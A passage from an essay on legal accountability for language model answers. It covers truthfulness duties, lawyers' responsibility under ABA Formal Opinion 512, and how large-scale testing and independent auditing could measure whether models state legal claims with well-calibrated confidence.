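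In a 2024 paper, *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed closing this kind of gap with a new legal duty for companies that provide language models. They worry about "careless speech", meaning plausible answers with subtle errors, oversimplifications or missing references to uncertainty. Each answer may do little damage, but together they could erode shared knowledge. They found that European law imposes duties of truthfulness mainly on particular professions and institutions.

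A duty to tell the truth is hard to apply when a question has no settled answer. A duty not to overstate would work better, and it is close to what the Massachusetts court required in *Williams v. Ely*. Its effect would depend on what counted as a breach. If a notice at the bottom of the screen satisfied the duty, developers would add the notice and change nothing else, much as companies produced boilerplate after 1995. If every wrong answer were a breach, developers would make their models hedge everything.

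Europe's new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they cover harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses like those from a bad settlement.

Accountability is clearer when a lawyer uses the model. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that lawyers remain fully responsible for work they produce with generative AI. How much checking they have to do depends on the tool and the task. The committee also thought that lawyers have to explain the specific risk to get a client's consent for putting confidential information into some of these tools, and that a general clause in the client's contract isn't enough.

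When a lawyer signs work that a model helped write, the client has someone to sue. The signature does less to make the work accurate, since lawyers have kept filing invented citations despite the fines. It also doesn't help people who ask a chatbot directly, because nobody signs the answer they get. If the model gave reliable confidence levels, a careful lawyer could use them to decide which of forty citations to check first, though a careless lawyer might skip the rest.

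### Checking thousands of answers

Malpractice law gives lawyers a reason to be careful and compensates clients. Training can at best replace the reason to be careful. If the Utah wife loses her share of the options because a model sounded too sure, releasing a better-calibrated version next year won't compensate her. That is a good reason to have liability rules even if training works.

But training and testing can use a long record, which malpractice law almost never has. If a lawyer gave a 60% chance of success in each of 200 finished cases, a tester can measure the lawyer's true success rate only to within about seven percentage points. With 10,000 answers at the same stated confidence, the margin for a model is about one point. This advantage shrinks quickly when the question is narrow, because 10,000 answers spread evenly over fifty states include only 200 about Utah.

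A tester can also put a model through tests that no lawyer would agree to take. The tester can ask the wife's question again as her husband, move the couple to Indiana, or remove the basketball ruling from the search results, and see whether the 60% changes. If the model writes "I searched Utah's published appeals decisions", the tester can check that claim against the search log. A client can rarely do the same with a lawyer's claim to have researched the point.

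Some of this work is already automated. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) instructs an AI auditor to look for subjects on which a model states disputed claims as settled fact. The auditor writes its own questions, such as what caused the Bronze Age collapse, and tests whether more than 33% of the model's answers contain no hedge at all. It mustn't tell the model to sound certain, as the prompt in the Indian contract-law study did, which weakened that study's design. An auditor could run the same test with open legal questions. It would also have to judge whether each hedge is informative, because even "this may depend on various factors" would count as one.

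Developers publish few calibration scores, even though the scores take little extra work to produce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a calibration score needs only a confidence level and a mark for each answer. Most tests already supply both, though long free-form answers are harder to score. They suggest that reviewers should treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the research, as they would missing details about how the model was trained.

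A long record covers only one version of a model, and developers replace models often. They can test the new version on the old questions, but by then its training data may include the answers. An overall score can also hide a serious error. If a model is 95% sure of its answers to 1% of questions and always gets them wrong, those errors make its average confidence only about one point too high. When a lawyer misreads Utah law, the harm is limited to that lawyer's clients, but a model may repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks.

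Who keeps the record matters too. In a malpractice case, the client's new lawyer usually looks for the fault and has a strong incentive to find it. A developer that tests its own model can choose easy questions or leave out bad results. Outside testers would need to write the questions, keep them secret until the test is over and publish the scores.
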